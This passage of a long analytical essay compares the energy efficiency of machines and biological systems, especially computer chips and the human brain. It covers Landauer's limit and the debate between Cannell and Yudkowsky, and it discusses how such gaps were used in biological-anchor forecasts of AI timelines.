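In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. He relied most on counting the signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, an electrical spike travels along its axon to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Each spike that crosses a synapse makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, by an amount that modellers summarize in one number, the synaptic weight.

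A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes pass through synapses each second. Matching the brain could take as little as 10¹³ FLOP/s if a computer needs only one FLOP to apply a synapse's weight to each spike, or as much as 10¹⁷ if synapses do something more elaborate that takes 100 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith argued that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, would not add much.

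Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain, such as the retina and the visual cortex, whose job computers can already roughly do. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹³ operations a second. Carlsmith trusted this method less, because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does or how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. His remaining methods rely on the volume of communication in the brain, which he did not check in detail, and on a physical limit that also underlies the dispute described below.

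Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and that doing so was unlikely (under 10%) to take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warned that those willing to talk to him may have favoured low estimates. Neuroscientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but in 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of conditions.

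Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and graphics chips, has since suggested a narrower range. His *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) estimates that the brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 years, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This is only a weak check on Carlsmith's estimate, because both start from the number of synapses and how often neurons fire.

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | V100, Christiano's figure | B200, 8-bit | B200, 8-bit, whole server and fuel |
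|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.5 worse | 1.0 better | 0.3 better |
| 10¹⁴ | 1.5 worse | level | 0.7 worse |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.5 worse | 1.0 worse | 1.7 worse |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.5 worse | 2.0 worse | 2.7 worse |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.5 worse | 3.0 worse | 3.7 worse |

The B200 chip alone is as energy-efficient as a brain that does 90 trillion FLOP/s, which is well inside Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation. Engineers improved efficiency by about 1 order of magnitude between the V100 and the B200, including the gain from the change of number format, while Carlsmith's range spans 4.

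### Fetching the numbers

FLOP/s per watt leaves out memory, which may be the brain's real advantage. Carlsmith assumed that a computer would have enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A synapse both stores a weight and applies it, whereas a chip usually has to fetch its weights from separate memory.

Fetching one 8-bit number from a graphics chip's memory takes at least 10⁻¹¹ joules, according to Jake Cannell in a discussion under a 2023 forum post, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. The B200 spends about 2×10⁻¹³ joules on an 8-bit operation, so a fetch takes at least 45 times as much energy as the arithmetic. The chip can reach its rated efficiency only by using each number many times after fetching it. If it had to fetch a weight for every spike through a synapse, the fetching alone would take 1 kilowatt at 10¹⁴ spikes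 a second, which is 50 times the brain's power.

A brain-sized network, with 10¹⁴ synapses at about 5 bits each, needs roughly 60 terabytes of memory for its weights. That is over 300 times the memory of a B200, so the network has to run on hundreds of chips at once. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, estimated that about 1,000 chips of the time could hold such a network and would have enough computing power to run 1,000 copies of it at the speed of a brain. He estimated that each copy would use about 1 kilowatt, 100 times the 10 watts he assumed for a brain.

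This undercuts one of Christiano's corrections. He lowered the brain's lead because the V100 moves more data per FLOP than he thought a brain needed, but Cannell thinks brains access far more memory per operation than chips do. The two may be counting different things, since a brain reads a weight without sending it anywhere. If we count access to weights, though, the brain's lead should be larger than 1 OOM.

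### What a chip costs to make

Christiano estimated that a brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and contains about 1.3 kilocalories per gram, or about 2,000 kilocalories (2 kilowatt-hours) in total. He guessed that a V100 cost $3,000 to manufacture. Twenty of them, enough to match his figure for the brain, cost $60,000, which would buy 1.2 million kilowatt-hours at $0.05 each. That is about 600,000 times the energy in the brain, a gap of 5.8 orders of magnitude. He thought this was 1 order of magnitude too high, though his summary table gives a gap of 4.

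The $3,000 leaves out research and development, which Christiano thought might account for a factor of 3 in the price. It still includes engineers' wages, very pure materials, memory, testing and a share of the cost of a factory whose equipment goes out of date in a few years.

Energy is a very small part of this. Chip factories use roughly 1 to 2 kilowatt-hours per square centimetre of silicon, and the V100's processor covers about 8 square centimetres, so making it takes on the order of 10 kilowatt-hours. If defective chips, memory and packaging raise that tenfold, the total is about 100 kilowatt-hours, 1/600 of the 60,000 that Christiano's conversion gives for $3,000. The conversion would then overstate the energy by 2.8 OOM, far more than the 1 OOM he allowed for. Twenty chips would take about 2,000 kilowatt-hours, leaving a gap of 3 OOM.

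The gap is also shrinking quickly by Christiano's price method. A B200 sells for roughly $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, divided by the same factor of 3 to exclude research, the 22% of a chip needed for 1,000 trillion FLOP/s costs about $2,600, equivalent to 52,000 kilowatt-hours. The gap is 4.4 OOM, down from 5.8. The B200 price also includes an unusually large profit, since Nvidia has recently kept more than 70% of its revenue after paying to make its products.

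A new brain cannot do much, however. By age 15, a person's brain, running at 20 watts, has used about 2,600 kilowatt-hours of energy from food, slightly more than the energy used to make the twenty chips. That energy supports learning as well as growth, so a fair comparison should also count the energy used to train an AI model.

### Landauer's limit

Engineers could close the remaining gap and then pass the brain only if physical limits allow it. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), a physics notebook page, gives the rule most people use to judge whether they do, and describes it as somewhat disputed. Under this rule, erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins.

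The rule follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which a memory cell and its surroundings together cannot lose possible states. A cell that might contain either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The surroundings therefore have to gain states, which they do by absorbing heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum heat is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.02 electronvolts (a unit for very small energies).

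At that energy per erasure, 20 watts is enough for 7×10²¹ erasures a second. If every FLOP in the brain erased at least one bit, the brain could do at most 7×10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith used as a ceiling. The physicist David Wolpert expected this ceiling to be far too high, noting in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. The physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation came anywhere near the limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020).

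### Yudkowsky's and Cannell's calculations

Yudkowsky (2021) wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He attributed this to the thousands of ions that neurons have to pump back across their membranes after each spike. By contrast, he noted that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP, may be close to 100% efficient. He used the brain's inefficiency to argue that engineers could build a mind that computes much more efficiently.

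Yudkowsky did not show his working, but a simple calculation gives almost the same number. Suppose the brain does 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, each erasing two 8-bit numbers, or 16 bits. At Landauer's limit, this takes about 0.00005 watts. The brain uses 20 watts, about 400,000 times as much.

Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about 1 OOM of the limit for its size. His minimum is much higher because he adds three costs:

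1. **Reliability.** A switch that uses only 0.02 electronvolts gives the wrong answer almost half the time, because heat jostles it. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is about 1%, and at 1 electronvolt errors are extremely rare.
2. **Precision.** Cannell thinks synapses multiply by analog means, using the number of charged particles that flow to represent a quantity. Counting N particles gives a random error of about √N, as with the photons in a camera. To tell 256 levels apart, which is 8-bit precision, √N must be about 256, so N is about 65,000. Cannell rounds up to 100,000 particles.
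3. **Wiring.** He treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must spend at least 0.1 to 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit. A brain has roughly a million kilometres of wiring carrying about ten bits a second, which comes to about 1 watt.

| What the minimum covers, at 10¹⁵ multiplications a second | Watts | Brain's distance from it (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital multiplication at Landauer's limit | 0.00005 | 5.6 |
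| Analog multiplication at 8-bit precision | 1 | 1.3 |
| Analog multiplication and wiring | 2 | 1.0 |

Precision accounts for most of the difference, and it is also the most flexible of Cannell's assumptions. Each bit of precision removed cuts the number of particles fourfold. He cites measurements that put the average precision of some synapses at around 5 bits, which would need 1/64 as many particles as 8 bits. But he argues that the most precise synapses use most of the energy, so the average number of particles falls by less than 64-fold.

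### Where the two sides part

In the discussion under the prize post, Yudkowsky asked Cannell how a signal that uses thousands of neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all moving irreversibly, could be anywhere near the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, since it reads a stored weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it. Yudkowsky replied that this did not explain why the brain needs 10,000 molecules to do those things. Another commenter later quoted the exchange under Yudkowsky's name.

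The square-root rule partly explains it. With 10,000 molecules, the random error is about 1%, which is small enough to tell about 100 levels apart, or between 6 and 7 bits. Using more molecules gives more precision, but in an analog design this takes a lot of energy, which a digital design can avoid. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a forum post, compares about 6,000 electronvolts for Cannell's analog multiplication with a minimum of 0.32 electronvolts for a digital one.

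The post also disputes the claim that reliability must use much energy. A reliable memory cell needs a lot of energy to represent a bit, but a well-designed machine could recover most of it when erasing the bit. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy.

According to *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020), reliably erasing a bit takes far more energy than Landauer's minimum when the control signal looks the same played forwards and backwards, and the energy required grows without limit as errors approach zero. The paper recommends developing control signals that are not symmetric in time. Cannell therefore seems right that common ways of erasing a bit use a lot of energy, and his critics seem right that no physical law requires engineers to use them.

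The wiring estimate fared worst. Steven Byrnes, one of the four people who won the prize for the best new technical arguments, rejected the tile model. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he explained that the voltage in a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at almost the same moment, so neighbouring pieces of wire never hold different bits and nothing has to be copied or erased from one to the next. Another winning entry calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying about 160 billion bits a second loses less than 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre as heat (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). That is less than a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as a lower bound. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk in favour of Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

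Cannell replies that he meant only conventional computers, which, like brains and today's chips, lose the energy in each bit they erase. He agreed that he should have said so more consistently. With that qualification, the two sides disagree less about the brain than about which limit matters. The brain is probably 5 to 7 OOM from Landauer's limit, as Yudkowsky said. It may also be within 1 or 2 OOM of the best slow, analog machine of its size, though this depends on Cannell's high figure for precision.

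For now, the practical limit matters more than Landauer's for forecasting chips. Cannell estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 were 1 to 2 OOM from the limit for conventional devices doing the same logic. The B200 does nearly three times as many 16-bit FLOP per joule as the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip in 2021, so chips have since closed about 0.5 OOM of that gap. If Cannell's estimate is right, conventional chips will end up between 0.5 OOM behind the brain and 0.5 OOM ahead of it in energy efficiency, assuming the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. To go much further, engineers would need analog chips, chips that keep weights where they use them, or machines that recover the energy in each bit.

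### Different budgets

Food, heat and skull size limit a brain, whereas a data centre's owner worries more about chip prices, electricity supply and how long a job takes. Building a brain takes about 2 kilowatt-hours and running it for 70 years takes about 12,000, so almost all the energy goes into running it. The B200 and V100 chips, by contrast, cost far more to buy than to run. The B200's share of its server's electricity costs roughly $3,900 over five years at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour.

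The cable example implies that engineers should be willing to waste energy to get more out of each chip, and they do so by running chips fast. A chip at a lower voltage and a slower clock would use less energy per operation, but its owner would need more chips to finish on time. Brains evolved to run slowly, with neurons firing at most about 1,000 times a second, roughly a million times slower than a chip's clock. Cannell argues that this lets the brain spread a small energy budget over a very large memory. Some of the gap in FLOP/s per watt therefore comes from a choice that engineers could partly reverse if electricity became scarcer than chips.

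Prices cannot explain the whole pattern, however. If they did, chips would compare best with brains on the energy used to make them, since engineers have the most reason to economize on manufacture. Instead, chips are at least 3 orders of magnitude behind on that measure and only about 1 behind on the energy used to run them. A better explanation is that cells assemble matter using little energy, which also puts kidneys and eyes far ahead of machines on manufacturing energy.

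Cooling also limits brains and chips in different ways. Cannell suggested that the brain is larger than it needs to be partly because a smaller one would overheat. He based this on how hot a brain would get if it could lose heat only by radiation, but commenters objected that blood cools a brain and metal heatsinks cool a chip. One commenter accepted that cooling may be a heavy burden for an animal but pointed out that the argument then has little bearing on machines, whose designers can pay for fans and pumps.

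A useful machine might be worth running even if it used much more energy than a brain. A commenter in the prize discussion imagined a computer that matched a person but used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. At 20 kilowatts, it would use about $1 of electricity an hour, well below the minimum wage in rich countries. Cannell largely agreed and thought the supply of chips was the tighter limit. He added that all the electricity in the world could run only about 250 million such machines. He also said that energy matters far more for robots, which have to carry their power supply.

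### Hardware and algorithms

FLOP/s per watt measures hardware efficiency. How much a system achieves with each FLOP depends on its algorithm, the procedure it follows. Hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency can differ enormously. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person adding 16,986 and 11,398 in their head. If this takes five seconds, the brain uses about 100 joules. A chip can do the sum in one operation, using around 10⁻¹³ joules. The chip is about 15 OOM more efficient at this task, although its hardware is 1 OOM less efficient by Christiano's estimate of the brain.

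Carlsmith's FLOP/s estimates mostly describe a computer that imitates the brain's signalling, so they assume the computer uses the brain's algorithm. He says the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* joked that Cannell had found the brain perfectly efficient only because he measured how well it simulates itself.

Yudkowsky thinks a better algorithm would need fewer FLOP/s than a brain uses, because neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a person who recognizes something in half a second must do it in no more than about 100 consecutive steps. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A fast machine can do the work of many slow ones by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

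A program that must find the sine of an angle in two steps has to look it up in a huge stored table, while one that may take 200 steps can work it out with almost no memory. Another commenter used this example to suggest that brains may be unable to use some good ways of thinking simply because those methods take too many steps in a row.

Cannell replies that long chains of steps require less arithmetic but may waste energy, because a fast processor spends most of its energy fetching numbers from distant memory. Parallel methods that keep their memory close by can use less energy overall even if they do more operations. This is plausible for tasks that draw on a lot of stored knowledge, such as recognizing a face, but much less so for arithmetic. Most tasks people would want an AI system to do fall somewhere between the two.

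Algorithms also differ in how much experience they need. Cannell estimates that a person thinks at about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime. He says OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as many, and that GPT-4 may have trained on 1,000 lifetimes of tokens. He thinks a brain still uses a similar amount of computation while growing up, because it is a much larger network and every token passes through more of it. For roughly the same number of FLOP, a developer could train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of experience, or a model 100 times smaller on far more experience.

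## Whether the gap is the same everywhere

Christiano was surprised that the gaps in his cases were so small and varied so little between fields. He estimated that they were typically 2 to 3 orders of magnitude for performance, with a further 2 to 4 for manufacturing. The forecast for AI depends on this consistency, because a forecaster can apply the gap measured for kidneys and leaves to the brain only if it is about the same everywhere.

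### The corrected gaps side by side

The table collects the corrected figures from the six groups of cases. The running gap compares the energy each system uses to do its job (for solar panels, the share of sunlight captured). The building gap compares the energy needed to make each system, estimated from its price using Christiano's conversion. The ratings show how well each running comparison meets the four conditions for a shared cost function.

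| Engineered system | Natural counterpart | Running gap (OOM) | Building gap (OOM) | Shared cost function | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia factory | Root nodules | 0.7 better | – | Good | Factories can run at 500°C |
| RAIBO2, four-legged robot | Person | 0.2 worse | – | Good | A person steered the robot |
| Artificial heart | Heart | 0.4 worse | 4.6 worse | Good | A heart has to last a lifetime |
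| Airliner | Albatross | 0.6 worse | – | Good | Airlines also pay for speed |
| Power-to-gas and liquefaction plants | Liver making fat | 0.3 worse | 2.2–3.2 worse | Fair | They start from different forms of energy |
| X2-N, humanoid robot on foot | Person | 0.8 worse | – | Fair | The robot must also roll and handle objects |
| Solar panel | Crop | 1.0 better | 3.3 worse | Fair | Plants also have to save water and nitrogen |
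| B200 chip, with server and fuel | Brain | 1.7 worse | 4.4 worse | Fair | Chips cost far more to buy than to run |
| Phone camera | Eye | 0.5–2.7 worse | 3.5–5.7 worse | Poor | They do different jobs |
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | 2–3 worse | 5.3 worse | Poor | Clinics gain little by saving power |

The building gap for the heart is based on a $1,000 assist pump, and the one for the solar panel comes from comparing it with duckweed. The chip's figures are based on the assumption that the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

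Fairer comparisons give a narrower spread. The four good comparisons range from 0.7 OOM better than nature to 0.6 worse, a spread of 1.3. Excluding the chip, the others range from 1 OOM better to about 2.5 worse, a spread of 3.5. The chip must be excluded because it is the case the others are supposed to predict. Two of the nine rows in Christiano's table are about chips, so part of the consistency he noticed came from the case he wanted to forecast.

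Nine comparisons are not many, though. Of the 126 ways to choose four of them, 14 have a spread of 1.3 OOM or less, using the midpoint of each range. Four comparisons picked at random would therefore be this consistent about one time in nine. The ratings are also judgements, and someone who already knows the gaps may be inclined to call comparisons with small gaps fair.

In the good comparisons, machines are also only 0.1 OOM worse than nature on average, much less than Christiano's 2 to 3 OOM. His large gaps in running efficiency came partly from rough inputs and partly from including devices, such as dialysis machines, whose makers had little reason to save energy.

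His figure for manufacturing has held up better. In all six pairs with a building gap, the machine does worse on building than on running by 1.9 to 4.3 OOM, close to his "further 2 to 4". However, converting price to energy overstates the energy unevenly, by a factor of 1.4 for ammonia, 5 to 6 for solar panels and about 600 for a V100 chip. Calculating the energy directly reduces the building gap from 3.3 to about 2.6 OOM for panels and from 5.8 to about 3 for the V100.

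### Alexander's verdict

Alexander discussed the table in his 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. He would have liked a neat rule for nature's advantage, like Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But he objected that the estimates span five orders of magnitude and change over time. Solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's version a few decades ago, he wrote, and may be better a few decades from now.

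The five orders of magnitude (OOM) range from solar panels' efficiency, which is 1 OOM better than plants', to payback and manufacture, which are both 4 OOM worse. Much of that range comes from listing figures for running and building in the same column. When they are separated, the gap in running energy still varies by 3.5 OOM in the corrected table, so the objection applies, but less strongly.

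His point about solar power is right for price and probably for payback, but wrong for efficiency. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and it converted about 6% of sunlight, more than crops do. The same machine can therefore lead nature from the start on one measure and trail it for decades on another.

Alexander still thought the table made the comparison of brains and machines "feel less mystical", since nature usually does better by some finite amount, often a few OOM, which forecasters can add to their error bars. How much the error bars widen depends on the spread of the gaps. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the estimate of the brain's computation has a standard deviation (a typical error) of 1 OOM, so that Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s covers two standard deviations on each side. The gaps in the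 good comparisons have a standard deviation of about 0.6 OOM, which would raise the total to 1.2. The gaps in the other comparisons, again excluding the chip, have a standard deviation of about 1.3 OOM, which would raise it to 1.6. The forecaster learns something from either figure only if the brain belongs with these cases.

### What would make the claim credible

The most detailed criticism of the constant-gap claim came from someone who defended using it. In December 2025, Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asking for evidence against his view that Open Philanthropy had let bad beliefs about AI timelines control its funding. One commenter replied that forecasts from biological anchors were bad, but better than every other kind of timeline forecast. The commenter was probably Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, since the commenter had worked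 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Shah studied for a doctorate.

Critics ask why a comparison with nature should predict anything when people build things by completely different means. The commenter's main reply was that forecasters had tested this reasoning on a few cases where they already knew the answer, and it "kinda sorta works". But the commenter also called the argument kind of crazy in an absolute sense.

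Another participant asked whether it would be a mistake to rely heavily on a crazy argument just because it was the best available. People can find crazy arguments for any date, so hearing one should hardly change anyone's mind. The commenter replied that even a rough argument can justify a large change of mind in someone who starts with almost no information. The commenter also gave a "medium" probability that biological anchors were a generally good way to think about the subject.

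The commenter then identified the constant-gap claim as the worrying part. It is hard to see why machines that work in unrelated ways should all trail nature by the same factor, and the support for it, Christiano's eight-page document, was "very small and fragile". The commenter listed what would make it more believable:

1. **An exact method.** The claim cannot hold for every possible measure, so someone has to specify which ones it covers. The commenter could not have repeated Christiano's work and been confident of following his intentions. A method should also explain how to apply the claim to AI, including why forecasters should compare the size of a brain with the size of a neural network instead of comparing the computation used to train each.
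2. **More precise estimates.** Many of the figures came from very rough arguments, accompanied by an assurance that they were probably not wrong by orders of magnitude.
3. **More cases.**
4. **A check at other dates.** The gap should also have been about the same across fields in, say, 1950 or 2000.
5. **A theory.** Someone should explain at least roughly why the gap would be constant, and then check that the forecast for AI fits that explanation.

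The commenter did not blame Open Philanthropy for leaving this undone. It would have been a lot of work, few people could do it, and many of them had more important things to do.

The corrected figures support the worry about precision. Four of Christiano's nine rows (artificial hearts, solar payback period, light detection and locomotion) changed by more than an order of magnitude, and all four gaps shrank. Newer machines explain part of the change for hearts and cameras, but the payback figure changed mostly because of better inputs.

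The four conditions for a shared cost function are a partial method, but they leave too many choices to the person applying them. For phone cameras, the gap changes by 2.2 OOM depending on whether one counts the eye's receptors or the points it can resolve. A stricter method would settle such choices before anyone calculated the gap.

It would also need a rule for excluding cases. *Brain Efficiency* puts the fastest nerve signals at about 100 metres per second, while signals in wires travel at about half the speed of light, a million times as fast. Faster nerves would help both predators and prey, so the gap isn't due to a lack of selection pressure. The four conditions exclude this case only because they cover efficiency, and speed is a measure of absolute performance.

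More cases would help most, because a few new ones could easily reverse a result based on a ten-row table. The 31 problems that AI Impacts has listed but not yet reported on would be a better sample than Christiano's, since the group made the list before calculating any gaps.

### The check at earlier dates

The check is easier at earlier dates because evolved machinery hardly changes over a few decades, so any change in the gap comes from engineering. The University of Oxford (2024) reported, for example, that the leaf enzyme Rubisco is still improving, but very slowly. If the gap was the same across fields in 2000 and again across fields in 2020, engineers must have improved by the same number of orders of magnitude in every field between those years.

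Christiano's notes give historical rates of improvement for panels, cameras and chips, and the histories of aircraft and fertiliser give others. Epoch AI has price figures. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of AI systems, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that this price fell 13-fold a year, 4 times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, 6 times as fast as computation, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity.

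A 13-fold fall each year is 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 11 a decade. Dividing 11 by 4, 6, 18 and 54 gives the rates per decade for the other technologies. The rate for batteries, 0.6 OOM a decade, agrees with the roughly hundredfold fall between 1991 and 2024 given in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

| What improved | Period | OOM per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given AI test score | 2021–2026 | 11 |
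| Price of DNA sequencing | Just over 20 years | 2.8 |
| Chips' FLOP per joule | 2000–2017 | 1.8–2.2 |
| Price of computation | 1940–2001 | 1.9 |
| Price of a camera, per pixel | 1991 to about 2018 | 1.4 |
| Chips' FLOP per joule, 16-bit | 2017–2024 | 1.0 |
| Price of lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 0.6 |
| Cameras' raw performance | Early 1990s to about 2018 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Price of solar panels | 1960s to about 2018 | 0.4 |
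| Aircraft's energy efficiency | 1903–1918 | 0.4 |
| Price of electricity | The century to 1973 | 0.2 |
| Aircraft's energy efficiency | 1918–1989 | 0.1 |
| Ammonia factories' energy efficiency | 1974–2014 | 0.04 |

These rates differ widely. The measures of energy efficiency alone range from 0.04 to about 2 OOM a decade, a 50-fold difference. Prices are a poor guide to gaps in efficiency, as solar panels and cameras show. The price of reaching a given AI test score also reflects better software and competition between companies. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, which would help explain why prices fall fastest just after a company first reaches that level.

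In 2000, chips were much further behind biology than aircraft were. Christiano's example, a Celeron processor from that year, did 25 million FLOP per joule, while a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts does 50 trillion. That gap was 6.3 OOM, or about 5.5 with the smaller improvement that Christiano thought more realistic. The Boeing 747-400, already in service, was 0.6 OOM behind the albatross, and ammonia factories were ahead of root nodules. Someone who used aircraft and factories to predict the efficiency of chips in 2000 would have been wrong by at least 5 OOM.

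The gap between chips and the brain had narrowed to 2.5 OOM by 2017, with the V100, and to about 1 OOM by 2024, with the B200, using the same estimate for the brain. (The 1.7 in the combined table also counts the server and the fuel burned at a power station.) Christiano compared chips with brains while this gap was passing through the range of 2 to 3 OOM that he found elsewhere, so the agreement between fields was partly a result of when he looked.

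The claim is more plausible if it is limited to mature technologies, such as aircraft and fertiliser, where progress has slowed and the gap has stabilised. But that version does not help forecast how efficient the first machines to match the brain will be, since they will belong to a young technology.

### Two explanations of a gap

The December 2025 commenter also sketched a theory that would predict a constant gap. It holds that evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible designs, and that whoever has searched more thoroughly has the better design, so the kind of machine would hardly matter.

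A simple model shows what the theory requires. Suppose that the share of possible designs at least x times as good as an ordinary one is 1/xᵃ, where a is a number that depends on the job. Someone who tries N designs will find that the best is about N^(1/a) times as good as an ordinary one, because about one design in N is that good. If evolution has tried R times as many designs as engineers have, it leads by

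gap in OOM = (log₁₀ R) / a

If R is a million and a is 3, the gap is two orders of magnitude. The formula doesn't depend on the quality of an ordinary design, so organs as different as leaves and kidneys could show the same gap.

But R and a would both have to be about the same in every field, and there is little reason to expect that. Chip companies have tested far more designs than dialysis machine makers, so R should be smaller for chips. The value of a can differ even between two measures of one product. Each doubling of production has cut the price of solar panels by 25.7% and their energy payback period by 12.8%. If production is a rough stand-in for the number of designs tried, 1/a is 0.43 for price and 0.20 for energy, and the same difference in search effort would produce a gap more than twice as large on price as on energy.

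Cannell's explanation is that evolution has very little left to improve. The forum question *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* attributes to him the claim that biological systems come within one order of magnitude of the best possible performance. In the comment it quotes, Cannell makes the slightly different claim that evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs, which can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, and that cells, eyes and brains work near physical limits.

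A design can be Pareto-optimal and still use far more energy than another. In the copper cable example, a thin cable that wastes a lot of electricity and a thick one that wastes little are both Pareto-optimal. The claim about physical limits is therefore stronger than the claim about Pareto optimality, and several of the cases test it. The table shows how far each system is from a perfect machine or, for ammonia and sunlight, from the limit in the right-hand column.

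| Job | Nature's distance from the limit (OOM) | Engineers' distance (OOM) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping blood | 0.6 | 1.0 | All the energy used moves blood |
| Turning fuel into movement | 0.7 (muscle) | 0.4 (power station and motor) | All the fuel's energy becomes movement |
| Making ammonia | 0.9 (root nodules) | 0.2 | The energy in the hydrogen |
| Converting sunlight | 1.0–1.2 (well-managed crops) | 0.1 | 32%, the most an ordinary silicon cell can convert |

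Nature is within about one order of magnitude of the limit in all four, much as Cannell claims. *E. coli* also grows using only about three times the minimum energy needed to assemble its parts. Thinner axons would let a brain hold more of them, but according to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, axons may already be about as thin as physics allows.

The limits explanation also accounts for the narrow spread among the good comparisons. Two systems that are each within 1 OOM of the same limit can't be more than 1 OOM apart. Pumping blood, making ammonia and moving a body all have such limits, and engineers have long been working towards them.

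Computing may be different. The brain is 5 to 7 orders of magnitude from Landauer's limit, and the distance falls to about 1 only under Cannell's assumptions about slow, analog machines. If those assumptions are wrong, the narrow spread in pumps and fertiliser comes from a nearby physical limit that chips do not have, and we could not safely expect the gap between chips and brains to end up as narrow.

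### Overtaking nature

Both explanations can fit today's gap, but they imply different outcomes as engineers catch up with nature. If the gap comes from search effort, engineers who keep trying new designs should pass nature's performance without slowing down and keep improving until they near a physical limit. If biology is already close to the limit, progress should slow as engineers approach nature's performance, and they should end up at most about 1 OOM ahead unless they change the materials or the kind of machine.

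*Brain Efficiency* applies this to chips. If the brain is 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) from the practical limits, Cannell expects hardware to improve by about another 6 OOM after it matches the brain, which he thought might take two decades at the rates of the time. At the slower rate since 2017, about 1 OOM a decade, it would take six. If the brain is near the limits, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it.

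Engineers have overtaken nature in two of the cases, and in both, progress slowed near a physical limit, well past nature's performance. Haber-Bosch plants have improved slowly since they came within a factor of 2 of the minimum energy. Solar panels outperformed crops from the start and are now close to the limit for silicon. Progress on aircraft, however, slowed while they were still about a factor of 4 (0.6 OOM) behind the albatross, although their designers also wanted speed.

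Progress in chips has slowed from about 2 orders of magnitude a decade to about 1, even though companies have spent far more on designing them. This fits the limits explanation better, because more search should have kept progress steady. But chips are approaching the limit for conventional chips, and engineers have escaped such limits before by changing the method, as when Haber-Bosch replaced the Birkeland–Eyde process.

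Matching nature's efficiency may also matter less than these arguments suggest. In the discussion under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, one critic told Cannell that a limit on efficiency would not stop anyone from making more chips. Cannell answered that this takes time and money, and that in 2023 Nvidia was not yet making a million high-end chips a year. Neither argued that a machine has to be as efficient as a brain to outperform one. Airliners are faster than any bird and can carry hundreds of people, even though they use about four times as much energy for their weight as an albatross.

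## How the comparison was used to forecast AI

In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and others forecast AI by estimating the brain's computing power and extending the trend in computer prices to find when a machine that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts usually put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She thought this was too early because they left out the work of finding a program that makes good use of such a machine. Developers now find such programs by training a model, which takes far more computation than running it. Cotra's 2020 report tried to estimate how much computation the training would take.

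### From the brain to a date

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She multiplied it by ten, partly as a penalty for human engineering, and so expected a transformative model built with the methods of 2020 to use about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is about three or four words.

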